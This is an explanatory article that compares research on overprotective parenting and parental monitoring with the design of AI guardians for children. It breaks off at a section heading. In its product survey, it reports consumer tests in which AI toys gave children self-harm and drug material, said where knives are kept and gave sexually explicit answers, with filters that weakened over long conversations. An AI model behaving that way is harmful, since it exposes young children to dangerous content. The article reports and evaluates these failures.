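# What research on intensive parental monitoring suggests about lifelong AI guardians for children

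## What would a lifelong AI guardian for a child be, and which parts exist today?

An AI guardian is an artificial-intelligence system that stays with a child for years, remembers the child's life, watches for danger, and can advise the child, step in or inform the parents. No company sells a complete one, and nobody has grown up with one, but companies do sell products that do part of the job, such as a chatbot with a special mode for teenagers, stuffed toys that hold conversations, and cameras that track a sleeping baby's breathing. A complete guardian would raise a question parents already face about how closely to watch over a child and when help becomes too much. Psychologists have studied that question in families for decades.

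"Guardian" loosely covers several separate jobs. The system can watch, which means collecting information about the child and the surroundings. It can also warn the child of a danger, give advice, do a task in the child's place, or inform an adult. "Stepping in" usually means either a warning or a task done for the child.

Suppose a nine-year-old girl walks ten minutes to a friend's house, wearing a smartwatch that runs such a system. The system watches her by tracking her location and picking up sound through a microphone. It warns her by sounding an alert when a van backs out of a driveway. If she asks which way to go at a corner she doesn't recognise, it advises her, and it could do so by asking what she remembers about the corner or by just saying "left". If it gives her turn-by-turn directions from her own front door, it does the task of finding the way for her. It informs an adult when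 it messages her father that she has arrived, or that she has stood still for a quarter of an hour.

On most days she would get there without any of this. If she worked out the corner for herself, she can probably find her way home when the battery is flat, but perhaps not if she followed instructions. Silent watching doesn't change the walk for her unless she knows about it and minds. The message to her father doesn't change the walk either, but it changes what he knows and may change what she tells him at dinner. Whether a guardian is good for her therefore has to be judged separately for each of the five jobs, and the evidence for each comes from a different source.

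The best-known forecast of something like a lifelong AI guardian came from Marc Andreessen, a cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI. In a June 2023 essay, he wrote that every child would have an infinitely patient AI tutor "by each child's side every step of their development", offering "the machine version of infinite love" (Prakash, 2023, *Marc Andreessen predicts that children will have their own A.I.-powered tutors*). He also predicted that every person would have an AI assistant, coach and therapist "present through all of life's opportunities and challenges" (Carrigan, 2024, *Marc Andreessen’s vision of the digital daemon*).

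A month later Andreessen, who had put OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT on his eight-year-old son's laptop, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that by the time the boy was 20 his AI would have "12 years of experience with him". *How Marc Andreessen uses ChatGPT to prepare his son* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Andreessen also said the AI would know everything the boy had ever done, what he did well, what he found difficult and what he wanted.

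These remarks describe a tutor and an ally. Andreessen doesn't mention danger or telling the parents anything, so his AI lacks two or three of a guardian's jobs. It does have the long memory a guardian would need. Andreessen said the AI would know how to correct for the boy's limitations, and a system with a precise record of what he finds hard could use it either to set him practice or to do the hard part for him.

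### What is on sale in late 2026

More than three of those twelve years have passed, and the closest product to Andreessen's tutor with a guardian's duties added is ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company places users in it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. Much of it concerns schoolwork. Study Mode guides teenagers through problems with questions and hints, and a homework reminder points them back to it when they seem to be looking for a shortcut. Other reminders suggest a break or caution against uploading a private picture. OpenAI's rules for under-18s also bar the chatbot from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings.

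Parents have a role only if they link their account to the teenager's. They can then set quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and switch features on or off, but OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* states that they cannot read the conversations. They may get a safety notification if trained reviewers at OpenAI find a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating, or if OpenAI deactivates the account over conversations about violence. The notification describes the type of concern but does not include the transcript. OpenAI warns that this is "not real-time monitoring" and may miss things. Either the parent or the teenager can end the link at any time, and OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does.

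Saved memories, which let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, are on by default in most regions. So is web browsing in ChatGPT Work, the part of the product that can run code and visit websites on the user's behalf. ChatGPT for Teens therefore has some version of all five functions. However, it monitors only conversations with ChatGPT, so neither the software nor the reviewers can detect a danger that a teenager doesn't mention there.

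AI toys for younger children put a chatbot inside a plush animal or a small robot. The Miko 3, a robot for ages 5 to 10, tells stories, teaches lessons and chats, and its maker, Miko, offers parents a dashboard of usage patterns. Other toys send parents transcripts, alerts or "insights" into the child's development. In theory, such a toy is closer to a guardian than ChatGPT is, because it sits in the child's room, may listen all the time, remembers past conversations and reports to the parents.

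Independent testers have found the toys bad at most of this. For *AI Toys*, a risk assessment by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, testers tried the Miko 3 and two other toys, Grem and Bondu, on accounts set to ages 6 to 13. They judged 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children, including material on self-harm and drugs, risky advice and unsafe roleplay. That share comes from testers' prompts, so it doesn't estimate what a child would hear in ordinary use. The findings on guarding are more relevant here. When a tester spoke of being hurt or scared, some toys suggested finding a trusted adult, some carried on as if it were a game, and some wouldn't engage. Alerts sold as "real-time" reached parents well after the event. Transcripts had missing words, and the developmental insights were based on only a small part of the child's life. Many questions about dinosaurs, for example, might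 show a deep interest, or only that the toy answers dinosaur questions well.

*AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (Daily Voice, 2026) describes tests of seven AI toys that the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, ran for its November 2026 report. The GoLabs AI Panda listed ten places in the house to look for knives, and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which its maker markets for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running. Both toys' safety filters grew less reliable as the conversation went on, which is a problem for any system meant to talk with the same child for years. The problem seems at least partly fixable. FoloToy's Kumma bear failed the 2025 test so badly that the company suspended sales for a time, but in the 2026 test it cut off inappropriate talk even in long chats. *Amazon pulls AI toys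 over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Miko 3 also improved, protesting less often when testers ended a conversation.

Those tests used adults, but Jenny Gibson and Emily Goodacre of the University of Cambridge watched children aged three to five play with Gabbo, a soft toy made by the company Curio. CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026) calls their work the first systematic study of such toys with under-fives. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy began its answer with "Don't worry!" and went on about how happy it was, according to UNB's *Researchers warn AI toys for toddlers may misread emotions, call for regulation*. Gabbo's software also could not tell a child's voice from an adult's, which a guardian would need to do to recognize the child in its care. Gibson and Goodacre did think such toys could help small children with language.

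Finally, there are AI baby monitors, which Brookings' *Generation AI starts early* (2026), a guide to products for children up to eight, lists among the technologies already in homes. These watch and inform, and do nothing else. Side by side, the products look like this:

| | Watches | Warns the child | Advises | Does tasks | Informs an adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Teens | Only its own conversations | Reminders about breaks and private images | Yes | Yes, online | A few kinds of serious concern, if a parent has linked |
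| AI toys with parent apps | Sound near the toy, sometimes pictures | Inconsistently | Yes, with lapses | Hardly | Summaries, transcripts, late alerts |
| AI baby monitors | Breathing, sleep | No | No | No | Yes |

None of these products would be much use to the girl on her walk. She is too young for ChatGPT for Teens, and a Miko 3 would be at home. A location-sharing app would show her father where she was but could not help her at the corner. No product combines a memory of the child that goes back years with the ability to watch her surroundings, warn her in time and reach an adult while it still matters. A child who outgrew a Miko 3 at ten would wait three years for ChatGPT for Teens and start there with an empty history. At 18 the link to the parents ends and the teen protections switch off, but the account itself continues with its other settings unchanged, as OpenAI's *What changes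 when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains. That continuing account is the only part of a lifelong guardian that could already be under way.

The market for AI toys may also shrink. Amazon has taken down AI toys from Miko, Curio and several other brands and now requires advance approval, Giella reports. California will halt sales of certain chatbot toys for under-16s for four years from January 2027, and New York will do the same for ages 12 and under for five years from February. Miko will ship new robots with AI conversation switched off until a parent turns it on, according to TWICE's *Miko To Implement ON/OFF Toggle For AI Features In Its Educational Toys*.

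### Why anyone would want one

These test results come from cheap toys built on chatbots made for adults, and it would be a mistake to dismiss the whole idea because of them. A good guardian would be different, and there is a serious argument for building one.

The argument starts from the fact that adult attention is scarce and unevenly spread. Axios' *Human attention is childhood's next digital divide* (2026) points to parents who work several jobs or lack child care, time or money. Racquel Gibson, a high school mathematics teacher in Miami quoted in OpenAI's launch post, says that not every student has someone at home to ask when they get stuck. OpenAI chose the quotation to sell a product, but she is plainly right. According to The National (2025), even PIRG's 2025 report accepts that chatbots could offer children personalised help with learning.

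Some children need more than help with homework. Some have a parent who is ill, addicted or absent, or who is a danger to them, and without an AI guardian they may have nobody to look after them. A machine doesn't get tired or lose its temper, it is there at three in the morning, and its memory could follow a child from one foster home to the next, when the adults who knew her are no longer around. It might detect a slow change, such as weeks of skipped meals, that no single teacher sees enough of her to notice. Children with devoted parents could also gain more freedom, since a father who would otherwise forbid his daughter to walk alone might allow it if he knew her watch could call for help.

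Today's products do least for the children this argument relies on most, those without a reliable adult. ChatGPT's safety notifications go to a linked parent, and Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* notes that many of the most important features need a parent to link accounts and set them. A teenager with no reliable adult can therefore get the tutoring without the safety notifications. Brookings also finds that subscription costs put most AI products for young children out of reach of most families worldwide. If prices fall, the worry is that AI will replace human company. Dana Suskind, a paediatric surgeon and early-childhood researcher at the University of Chicago, warns in the Axios piece of two tracks of childhood, one full of human company and one in which AI stands in for it. The case for a guardian is strong where it fills a gap and much weaker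 where it replaces a person who would have been there, but the same device can do both in the same home.

### Why the nearest evidence comes from parents

No one can yet study children who grew up with an AI guardian. R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's research, told Daily Voice that the full effects of AI companions will stay unknown until the first generation raised with them is grown. The best direct evidence on small children comes from the Cambridge observations, which recorded them meeting a talking toy for the first time, according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. Those observations don't show how growing up with such a toy would affect a child.

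Parents have always watched their children, warned and advised them, done things for them and told other adults about them. Parents vary widely in how much they do of each, and researchers have followed some of their children for years. No other body of research covers these five jobs over nearly as much of a person's life, though children may trust an AI guardian or attach to it differently than they would a parent.

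In that research, *overparenting*, also called overprotective or helicopter parenting, means help, control or protection beyond what a child's age calls for. The father who still walks his daughter to the friend's door at thirteen is probably an example. *Parental monitoring* is what parents do to find out where their children are, what they are doing and with whom. It differs from *parental knowledge*, which is what parents actually know, because much of that knowledge may come from *disclosure*, the things a child tells them unasked. *Autonomy support* means guiding a child by giving reasons, offering real choices and taking the child's view seriously. It does not mean leaving the child alone. A father who explains why his daughter should cross at the lights, lets her pick the route and insists that she be home by five is supporting her autonomy and also providing *structure*, meaning clear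 rules, expectations and feedback.

Two numbers recur in the results. A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two things move together, from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. Its square is the share of variation the two have in common, so an *r* of 0.2 means they share only 4%. A standardised difference, written *d*, is the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, the average child in the higher group scores above about 69% of the lower group when *d* is 0.5, and above about 58% when *d* is 0.2. With no difference between the groups, the figure would be 50%.

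A correlation also doesn't show what causes what. If a survey finds that children of hovering parents are more anxious, the hovering may have made them anxious, the parents may hover because their children were already anxious, or an anxious temperament may run in the family. The *r* could be the same in all three cases.

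## Does overprotective parenting harm children?

An AI guardian that warned, advised and stepped in at every opportunity would treat a child much as an overprotective parent does. Young people with overprotective parents report more anxiety and depression, but the link is small, and it is hard to tell how much of it the parents cause.

*Associations Between Overparenting and Offspring’s Mental Health* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pooled 44 studies with 21,607 participants. Overparenting correlated with anxiety at *r* = 0.16 and with depression at *r* = 0.20. Squaring these correlations shows that overparenting is associated with only about 3% of the variation in anxiety among young people and 4% of the variation in depression. A student whose parents score one standard deviation above average on overparenting would be expected to score 0.2 standard deviations above average on depression,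 higher than about 58% of students.

The averages are fairly solid. The average for depression stayed between 0.19 and 0.21 when any single study was left out. For anxiety, a statistical check suggested that some results were missing from the published record, and when Hu and colleagues added 11 estimated results to fill the gap, the correlation rose slightly, to 0.19. But the studies disagree a good deal. More than 90% of the spread in their results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so an average of 0.2 probably combines stronger links in some groups with weak or absent ones in others.

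### Mostly students, mostly asked once

About 86% of the studies that Hu and colleagues pooled concern emerging adults, mostly university students of around 20, and no sample has an average age below 12. But what counts as too much help for a student may be ordinary care for a small child. In *The longitudinal relationship between helicopter parenting and depressive symptoms among university students*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a scale to ask Chinese students whether their parents make the crucial decisions about where they live and work and which courses they take, yet parents normally decide where a nine-year-old lives.

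The link with anxiety was stronger among adults (*r* = 0.175) than among adolescents (0.113). Hu and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that control does more harm as the need for independence grows. Parents who still run a 20-year-old's life may also often be responding to problems the 20-year-old already has. Under either explanation, it would be wrong to conclude from this trend that overprotection has no effect on a six-year-old.

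Research on younger children uses other measures and does find links. *Behavioral Inhibition in the Second Year of Life* reports that overprotective parenting in early infancy predicted behavioural inhibition, a lasting wariness of new people and things, in the second year. In *The Role of Experiential Avoidance and Parental Control*, parental control accounted for 7% of the variation in child anxiety (an *r* of about 0.26), and an earlier meta-analysis had found a similar share. But control is broader than overprotection, because a parent can be controlling by being strict or critical without shielding the child from anything.

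### Does culture change the answer?

Some East Asian studies find neutral or even positive results. In research reviewed by Hu and colleagues, parental overinvolvement sometimes went with fewer depressive symptoms and greater life satisfaction. Their own pooled results support the link with life satisfaction in non-Western samples, where students with more overprotective parents were slightly more satisfied with their lives (*r* = 0.15). In the United States and other Western countries, the link was absent or negative. Hu and colleagues think that where families prize interdependence and duty to parents, students may see close involvement as a sign of care, while students elsewhere may find it intrusive.

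Overparenting may still be harmful in East Asia. Culture made no significant difference to the pooled links with anxiety or depression. *A Systematic Review of “Helicopter Parenting” and Its Relationship With Anxiety* (Vigdal and Brønnick, 2022) also found links in Asia, Europe and the Americas. In one of the studies it reviewed, controlling parenting was associated with depressive symptoms among both Belgian and South Korean high school students. Among the Chinese students studied by Wang and colleagues, the correlation between helicopter parenting and depressive symptoms was 0.24, a little above Hu's average.

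So a student in Seoul or Shanghai may be both more satisfied with life and more depressed than a classmate whose parents are less overprotective. That would make sense if parents who make their children's decisions also give them more time, money and affection, and all of this is measured as one parenting style. The data make it hard to explain this further, because Hu and colleagues could only compare broad groups of countries, and families within China or the United States also differ.

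### Do anxious children draw protection?

Suppose the nine-year-old on her way to her friend's house is afraid of dogs, and her father notices and starts walking with her. A survey would record an anxious girl and an overprotective father, although her fear came first. Or suppose he hovers because he is anxious himself, and she has inherited his tendency to be anxious. She might then be just as anxious if he stopped hovering.

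Of the 38 studies that Vigdal and Brønnick reviewed, 31 relied entirely on the child's account, and in most of those the "child" was a student or an older adult. Someone who is depressed may remember or judge their parents more harshly. Their low mood would then raise their scores for both depression and overprotective parenting, and the two would correlate even if their parents had behaved like everyone else's.

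Surveys that collect all their data at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they make up 83% of the studies in Hu's meta-analysis. Vigdal and Brønnick found only five studies that followed people over time, and judged none of them good enough to show that helicopter parenting comes before anxiety or depression. Among the one-time surveys, nine of eleven found a direct link between helicopter parenting and depression, but only five of ten found one with anxiety.

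One of the stronger long-term studies in the review, by Rogers and colleagues, followed 500 adolescents from about age 12 to 19. A minority described their parents as highly controlling throughout, and these adolescents reported much more anxiety than the rest (*d* = 1.05 for mothers' control and 0.8 for fathers'). The gaps in depression were far smaller, at 0.34 and 0.06. The anxiety gaps are large, but they compare an unusual group with everyone else, and the adolescents rated both their parents and their own anxiety. The study also measured psychological control, which usually means pressure through guilt or withdrawn affection and is quite different from a father walking his daughter to the door.

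Another of the five studies, covering 376 families in Italy, Colombia and the United States, found that more parental control was associated with *less* later anxiety and depression. Vigdal and Brønnick call this surprising and advise caution, probably rightly, but the result shows how unsettled the long-term evidence was in 2022.

Later research has not made the answer much clearer. Wang and colleagues surveyed 491 Chinese students three times at six-month intervals, measuring first helicopter parenting, then exercise and physical self-esteem (how students rate their own bodies and abilities), and finally depressive symptoms. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on helicopter parenting scored about 0.21 standard deviations higher on depressive symptoms a year later, with exercise and physical self-esteem held constant. They also tested whether overcontrolled students exercise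 less, think less of their bodies and become depressed as a result. The results were consistent with this explanation, but it accounted for only about 13% of the total association between helicopter parenting and depressive symptoms.

The survey's main weakness is that it measured depression only at the end. Students who were already depressed at the start, and whose parents had stepped in because of it, would produce the same result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that they cannot tell whether the parenting led to the depression or the reverse. Without a starting measurement of depression, the study can't show that anyone became more depressed, even though spacing out the questionnaires makes it look more like evidence of cause and effect.

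Scowen (2025), in *Parenting Behaviours and Child Anxiety*, did account for where each adolescent started. Using data from a British research network on young people's mental health, Scowen tested whether adolescents who saw their parents as overcontrolling later became more socially anxious, and whether socially anxious adolescents later saw more control. After also adjusting for depression, sex and area deprivation, Scowen found no evidence of a two-way relationship. Scowen concludes that parental overcontrol may matter less for older adolescents, which fits poorly with the idea that its harm grows with age. The result doesn't contradict Wang's on depression, because social anxiety is only one kind of distress.

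Twins offer another way to test whether parents are influencing children or children are influencing parents. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. A mother's own genes and habits are the same for both of her twins, so if mothers treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, heritable traits in the children must be influencing how their mothers treat them.

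*Does childhood anxiety evoke maternal control? (2010)* applied this method to 265 pairs of eight-year-old twins. Observers rated how controlling each mother was while she and the child used an Etch A Sketch, a drawing toy with two knobs, so the measure didn't depend on anyone's memory of their parents. Children whose mothers showed extreme control reported more anxiety. But the children's genes accounted for about 63% of the variation in how controlling the mothers were, and the overlap between control and high anxiety was mainly genetic. The researchers concluded that the children's anxiety had probably prompted the control.

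This twin evidence is the best evidence that the girl's fear of dogs may come before her father's hovering, but the parents may still contribute to her fear. If a child's timidity leads her parents to control her more, and that control makes her more timid, the twin method will count this as genetic overlap too, because it starts with her temperament.

Adoption studies suggest that children can affect their parents even when they share no genes. *Associations Between Infant Negative Affect and Parent Anxiety Symptoms are Bidirectional* reports that adopted babies' distress and their adoptive parents' anxiety predicted each other. The study did not measure how protective the parents were, but anxiety is a likely source of overprotection.

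### What happens when researchers tell parents to be controlling

Experiments address reverse causation because the researcher decides how the parent behaves. In a pilot experiment published in 2008 with 26 children aged 7 to 13, De Wilde and Rapee randomly assigned mothers to be either very controlling or minimally controlling while their child prepared a practice speech. The children then prepared and gave another speech alone.

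According to Scowen, who also reviewed twenty experiments on parenting and child anxiety, children in the controlling group showed much more anxiety during that speech. The mothers' instructions accounted for roughly a third of the variation in observed anxiety, although the children themselves didn't report feeling more anxious. Only a large difference can reach statistical significance in a study this small, so the measured size of the effect is unreliable. The instructions were also flawed because they suggested that mothers give their children a sense of how capable or incapable they were, so some children may have been reacting to discouragement.

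Thirlwall and Creswell (2010), in *The impact of maternal control on children's anxious cognitions, behaviours and affect*, removed that flaw and tested the idea on younger children. They visited 24 children aged four and five at home and showed each mother a training video. Each mother then helped her child prepare two speeches, one about the family and one about a fun day out, spending ten minutes on each. For one speech, she sat close, gave constant directions and wrote on the child's paper. For the other, she sat back, went along with the child's ideas and helped only when asked. Half the mothers took the controlling role first. The mothers followed their instructions, averaging 10.1 out of 12 on a scale of controlling behaviour in the controlling role and 0.7 in the other.

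The children expected to do worse after the controlling preparation. On a five-point scale where 5 meant "a lot worse" than other children, their average prediction was 2.43, compared with 1.45 when the mother had held back. They were also more scared, averaging 2.57 compared with 1.80 on another five-point scale. But they were already more scared on the controlling occasion before the mothers began to help, averaging 2.14 compared with 1.80, so control seems to have added about 0.4 points of fear rather than the full 0.8.

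During the speeches, observers saw only slightly more anxious behaviour after controlling preparation, and the difference could have been chance (*p* = .09). Control did seem to affect children whose mothers had described them as generally anxious. They behaved more anxiously when their mothers took charge, while calmer children behaved slightly less anxiously. Afterwards, the children rated their performance almost identically in the two conditions (1.71 and 1.70), so whatever doubt the controlling mothers had caused did not last beyond the speech.

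Burniston (2025), in *Why Children Develop Anxiety Problems*, repeated the experiment with 25 non-anxious fathers and their young children. The children again said they felt more scared after controlling help. But they did not expect to perform worse, and the help had no effect on their heart-rate variability, a measure of how the body handles stress. Naturally inhibited children were not more affected than others. The study therefore supports the finding that controlling help increases reported fear, but weakens the case that it damages confidence or affects anxious children most.

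Greening (2011) reports a contrary result in *The impact of an Experimental Manipulation of Maternal Involvement on Children's Anxiety*. Greening gave 38 children aged 8 to 11 two sets of hard puzzles that involved fitting small shapes into a larger outline. The mother, who had the answers, guided the child throughout one set and encouraged the child to work alone on the other. The children avoided the task less when their mothers were highly involved, and tended to report less worry. They also felt less in control of the puzzles, but that didn't make them more anxious.

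The timing may explain the difference. Greening asked how worried the children had felt while they were doing the puzzles, with their mothers beside them. In the speech experiments, the mother helped first and the child then had to perform alone. A controlling adult may well reassure a child while present but leave the child less sure of managing without help. That would fit what children reported in Thirlwall and Creswell's, Burniston's and Greening's experiments, but not in De Wilde and Rapee's, where children reported no extra anxiety after controlling help. A direct test would measure the same children's fear during the help and after it stops. The effect on learning would have to be measured separately, because a child can feel calm without learning anything.

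Parents also protect children by keeping them away from whatever frightens them. *Helping anxious parents to help their children* describes a short video tutorial that reduced this "avoidance parenting". Afterwards the children were more willing to approach things they feared, whether or not they or their parents were anxious to begin with. The result is useful because the study tested a change that a worried parent might actually make.

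Programmes for families with anxious children offer weak evidence for the same conclusion. Burniston cites a meta-analysis in which the results of programmes that worked only with parents did not differ significantly from those of more comprehensive programmes focused on the child. However, the children's own reports showed no significant improvement, so parents may notice a change that their children do not. These programmes also teach parents many things besides being less protective, so even a clear success wouldn't show that reduced protection was the cause.

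The experiments give better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. Only two of the twenty experiments in Scowen's review concern parental control, and she and a colleague rated just two of the twenty as strong. Findings about what parents communicate are more consistent. Children become more afraid when a parent acts frightened or tells them that an unfamiliar animal or stranger is dangerous. Overprotective parents often do this as well as taking control, so some of the harm attributed to protection in surveys may come from the message that the world is dangerous.

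### How large could the effect be?

Suppose first that the whole correlation between overparenting and depression is causal. Imperfect questionnaires make correlations look smaller than they are, but with scales as reliable as those Wang and colleagues used, an observed correlation of 0.20 would correspond to a true correlation of only about 0.23. One standard deviation more overparenting would then raise a young person's depression score by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. That is a reasonable ceiling for the average effect, at least among the students who make up most of the evidence.

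The true effect is probably well below that. Anxious children prompt their parents to protect them more, families share genes, and unhappy students may judge their parents harshly, all of which would inflate the correlation. But parents probably do have some effect, since children in the speech experiments twice reported more fear after controlling help. Around 0.1 seems a sensible guess for the lasting effect, though zero is still possible. At 0.1, a student of average mood whose parents became one standard deviation more protective would go from scoring higher than 50% of students to scoring higher than about 54%.

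An effect of that size cannot explain much of the recent rise in mental illness among young people, which some writers blame on helicopter parents. Vigdal and Brønnick cite a 63% increase in depression among Americans aged 18 to 25 between 2009 and 2017. If the rate rose from 8% to 13%, for example, and depression scores follow a bell curve, the average score would have had to rise by about 0.28 standard deviations. Even if the full correlation of 0.20 were causal, parents would have had to become 1.4 standard deviations more protective in eight years. The average parent in 2017 would then have been more protective than about 92% of parents in 2009, which is implausible even if parents did change.

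A small average effect doesn't rule out serious harm to some children. Thirlwall and Creswell's results suggest that the girl who is frightened of dogs could lose more from constant protection than a bolder friend would, though Burniston's results do not. Years of protection might also have a larger effect than a single afternoon. In the experiments Scowen reviewed, the parents' behaviour lasted between 30 seconds and 45 minutes where the researchers reported its length, so nobody knows whether the effects add up or wear off.

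Thirlwall and Creswell's study gives one reason to think the harm from overprotective parenting depends on what happens after the parent steps in. The children were scared after their mothers took over, but they then gave their talks alone and thought they had done as well as ever. If a mother had responded to the fear by cancelling the talk, her child would have had no chance to find that out.

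## Do parental monitoring and tracking apps keep children safe?

Nobody has yet shown that tracking apps prevent harm. Tracking could in principle protect children without the downsides of overprotection, because a parent who follows a child's walk on a map still lets the child walk alone. Teenagers whose parents know a lot about their lives do tend to stay out of trouble, but parents seem to learn most of what they know from the teenagers themselves.

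This research measures safety narrowly. Most of it concerns people aged 10 to 18, and the usual outcomes are delinquency (theft, vandalism, violence), alcohol and drug use, and anxiety or depression. None of the main studies counted road accidents or cases in which a parent used a phone to find a lost child.

### Where parents' knowledge comes from

American television advertisements once encouraged parents to keep track of their children. One asked, "It's 10 o'clock – Do you know where your children are?" In another, a parent explained how they knew that their child didn't smoke: "I ask!" Many studies seemed to support this advice, but most of them measured what parents knew rather than whether they monitored their children, as Tilton-Weaver and Marshall explain in *A Historical Overview of the Field*. Researchers asked teenagers how much their parents "REALLY know" about what they did and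 where they went, and found less delinquency among those whose parents knew more.

*Parental Monitoring* (Stattin and Kerr, 2000) distinguishes parents' monitoring from their knowledge of what their children do. The study surveyed 703 fourteen-year-olds in Sweden and compared three possible sources of that knowledge: parents' questions, rules requiring teenagers to report plans or ask permission, and what teenagers chose to tell their parents. Parents' knowledge came mainly from what teenagers chose to tell them.

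This changes what the older findings mean. If the girl from the walk, at fourteen, comes home from a party with nothing to hide and tells her father about it, a survey will record a well-informed father and a well-behaved daughter. But his knowledge didn't keep her out of trouble. If anything, he has that knowledge because she behaved well. The practical advice changes too, from checking up on teenagers to being someone they will talk to.

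Kerr and Stattin described the disclosure they measured in their Swedish work as voluntary, but according to Tilton-Weaver and Marshall, only one of their questions asked whether the teenager was willing to tell. A girl who talks because her father questions her at the door could therefore count as a discloser, even though some of the credit belongs to his questions. Still, studies in the United States, Chile and the Philippines also found that whether parents knew something depended on whether teenagers revealed or hid it. Some Chilean teenagers told their parents almost everything even though their parents hadn't been monitoring them.

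### Can watching work if the parent learns nothing?

Aks, Schwarz‐Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, agree that parents learn most of what they know from their children's disclosures, but reject the conclusion many researchers tacitly drew from this, that monitoring matters only as a way of finding things out. If that were true, parents who learn little by monitoring would also achieve little by it. But monitoring might change a teenager's behaviour in other ways.

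To test this, researchers split the link between monitoring and behaviour into a part explained by parents' knowledge and a part that isn't. In the best example, Lippold and colleagues followed 780 families in rural American communities. They measured monitoring in the autumn of sixth grade, when children are 11 or 12, knowledge the following spring, and substance use and delinquency two years after that. Each extra point of monitoring went with 0.29 extra points of knowledge, and each extra point of knowledge went with 0.12 points less substance use. Multiplying the two gives a difference of about 0.035 points through knowledge. Among families whose parents knew equally much, each extra point of monitoring still predicted 0.20 points less substance use. Knowledge therefore accounted for 0.035 of the total difference of 0.235 points, or 15%. For delinquency, the share was 34%.

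Aks and colleagues found only three published studies that ran this kind of test. They report that knowledge accounted for 6% to 34% of the effect, so most of it came from other factors.

Those percentages are much less reliable than they seem. The three studies included 16 tests, but only five yielded a percentage, all from two of the studies. In the third, by Fletcher and colleagues, teenagers whose parents monitored more closely used *more* alcohol or drugs once the parents' knowledge was held constant, so a percentage would have made no sense. The 6% also appears to be a mistake. It comes from a study of 206 low-income families, and applying the formula that gives the other four percentages to that study's figures for antisocial behaviour gives 39%, which would make the range 8% to 39%. Questionnaires also measure knowledge imperfectly, and any knowledge they miss is counted in the share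 for "everything else".

The general argument still holds. In Lippold's study, the part of the link between monitoring and substance use that did not run through parents' knowledge was too large to attribute to chance. For delinquency, that part was only 0.04 points and could easily be zero. So monitoring probably does something besides inform parents, at least for alcohol and drug use, but how much is unknown.

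Parental monitoring could affect a teenager's behavior in several ways. A parent's questions may bring the family's rules to mind when the teenager is out with friends. Trying to meet a friend's parents shows the teenager that the parent is paying attention, even if the meeting never happens. A parent with a false suspicion may impose a curfew that happens to keep the teenager out of trouble.

The most important way tracking apps can keep children safe is by deterrence. Aks and colleagues describe a parent who switches on location tracking and then never opens the app. The teenager may still stay away from a house where people are drinking, knowing that the parent could look.

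If trackers do work by deterrence, a parent who tracks in secret won't deter anything, because the effect depends on what the teenager believes. Deterrence also affects only what she chooses to do, so it might keep her from a party but can't protect her from a van backing out of a driveway. It fails, too, if she leaves her phone at a friend's house or discovers that her father never looks at the app. It is plausible that an app deters even when the parent never opens it, but this is still a thought experiment, and nobody has measured how often any of this happens.

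### What changes inside one family

Most studies so far compare one family with another, but families differ in many ways. Parents who ask a lot of questions may also be richer, warmer or less tired. It is better to compare the same family in different years.

Kapetanovic, Boele and Skoog (2019), in *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency*, made that comparison with 1,515 Swedish teenagers, surveyed three times between the ages of about 13 and 15½. They measured each family against its own average, testing whether a year in which a teenager told the parents more than usual came before a year with less delinquency than usual. Anything about the family that stays the same, such as the teenager's basic temperament, therefore drops out of the calculation.

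Disclosure by teenagers mattered most. When they told their parents one standard deviation more than usual, their delinquency was 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations lower the next year. After a year of more delinquency, teenagers also told their parents less, but this link was weaker (0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations). Delinquency fell by about 0.06 standard deviations the year after parents tightened the rules, but didn't change after parents asked more questions.

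Questions may still do some good indirectly. Teenagers disclosed more (by 0.16 to 0.17) after a year in which their parents asked more than usual, and parents asked more after a year of more disclosure, so each seems to encourage the other. But multiplying the effect of questions on disclosure by the effect of disclosure on delinquency gives a reduction in delinquency of only about 0.03 standard deviations after two years. Asking a daughter about her day probably does little to keep her from shoplifting, though a parent may have better reasons to ask.

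These results rely entirely on the teenagers' own answers, even about their parents' behaviour. Delinquency was also rare, with an average score barely above "never", so the results depend on a fairly small number of teenagers. The third who had dropped out by the last survey had been slightly more delinquent at the start. An earlier Dutch study that used the same approach found no effect of disclosure on later delinquency, although with 309 participants it could easily have missed one. The method also can't rule out other causes that change over time, because it only controls for what stays constant in a family. For example, a girl who finds a steadier group of friends may start talking more at home and stop stealing, without either change causing the other.

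A teenager who says little isn't necessarily keeping secrets. *Cross-Cultural Examination of Links between Parent–Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Psychological Problems* (Kapetanovic, Rothenberg and colleagues, 2020) followed 1,087 teenagers from age 13 to 15. They came from 12 cultural groups in nine countries, including China, Kenya, Jordan and Colombia. Those who kept more secrets at 13 had slightly more behaviour problems at 15, after allowing for the problems they already had (coefficients of 0.05 to 0.12). The parents' questions and rules predicted neither behaviour problems nor anxiety and depression.

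The reverse link was stronger. Behaviour problems at 13 predicted more secrecy at 15, with coefficients of 0.13 to 0.22. So secrecy seems to be at least as much a sign of trouble as a cause of it, and forcing teenagers to reveal their secrets might not remove the trouble. The researchers report the link from secrecy to behaviour problems in all 12 groups, but with around 90 teenagers in each, only a large difference between cultures would have shown up.

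### When questions feel like prying

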